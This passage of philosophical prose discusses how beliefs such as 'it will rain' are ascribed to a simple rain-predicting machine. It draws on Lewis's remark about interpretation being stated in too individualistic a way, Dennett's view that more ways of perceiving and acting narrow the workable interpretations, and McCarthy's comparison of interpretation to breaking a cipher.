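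The interpreter may also have to look beyond the individual machine. If the sprinkler caused most of its rain readings, "it will rain" was true on only 5 of the 40 days, and a principle that requires beliefs to be mostly true would reject that content. But Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that he had stated his problem in "an unduly individualistic way", since Karl is not the only one of his kind. If there are 99 similar machines on hillsides without sprinklers, the recall comes before real rain on 99 × 30 + 5 = 2,975 of the hundred machines' 4,000 days, or about 74 per cent. We can then say that the recall means rain in all of them and that one machine has had bad luck. This is reasonable if the machines have a common design and job, but it makes the content depend even more on things outside the machine.

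Ascribing beliefs about rain to a better-equipped machine would require less charity. Suppose the machine could also hear rain on a roof, see clouds and detect whether the sprinkler's tap was open, and had learned to ignore a wet sensor when the roof was silent and the tap was on. Someone who thought it was only predicting its rain sensor's readings would often be wrong about what it did, whereas someone who thought it was tracking rain would usually be right. It would also be much harder to put such a machine to work at a railway crossing. Dennett thinks that as a system gains more ways of perceiving and acting, fewer interpretations of its states remain workable, until in practice only one is left.

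McCarthy compares interpretation to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers almost never find two different solutions to a message unless it is very short. The machine with one hatch is like a very short message, because "it will rain" is only one of several beliefs that would fit its behaviour. If the machine had several independent ways of detecting rain, and several actions that only rain would make worthwhile, its behaviour would rule out most of the other beliefs.
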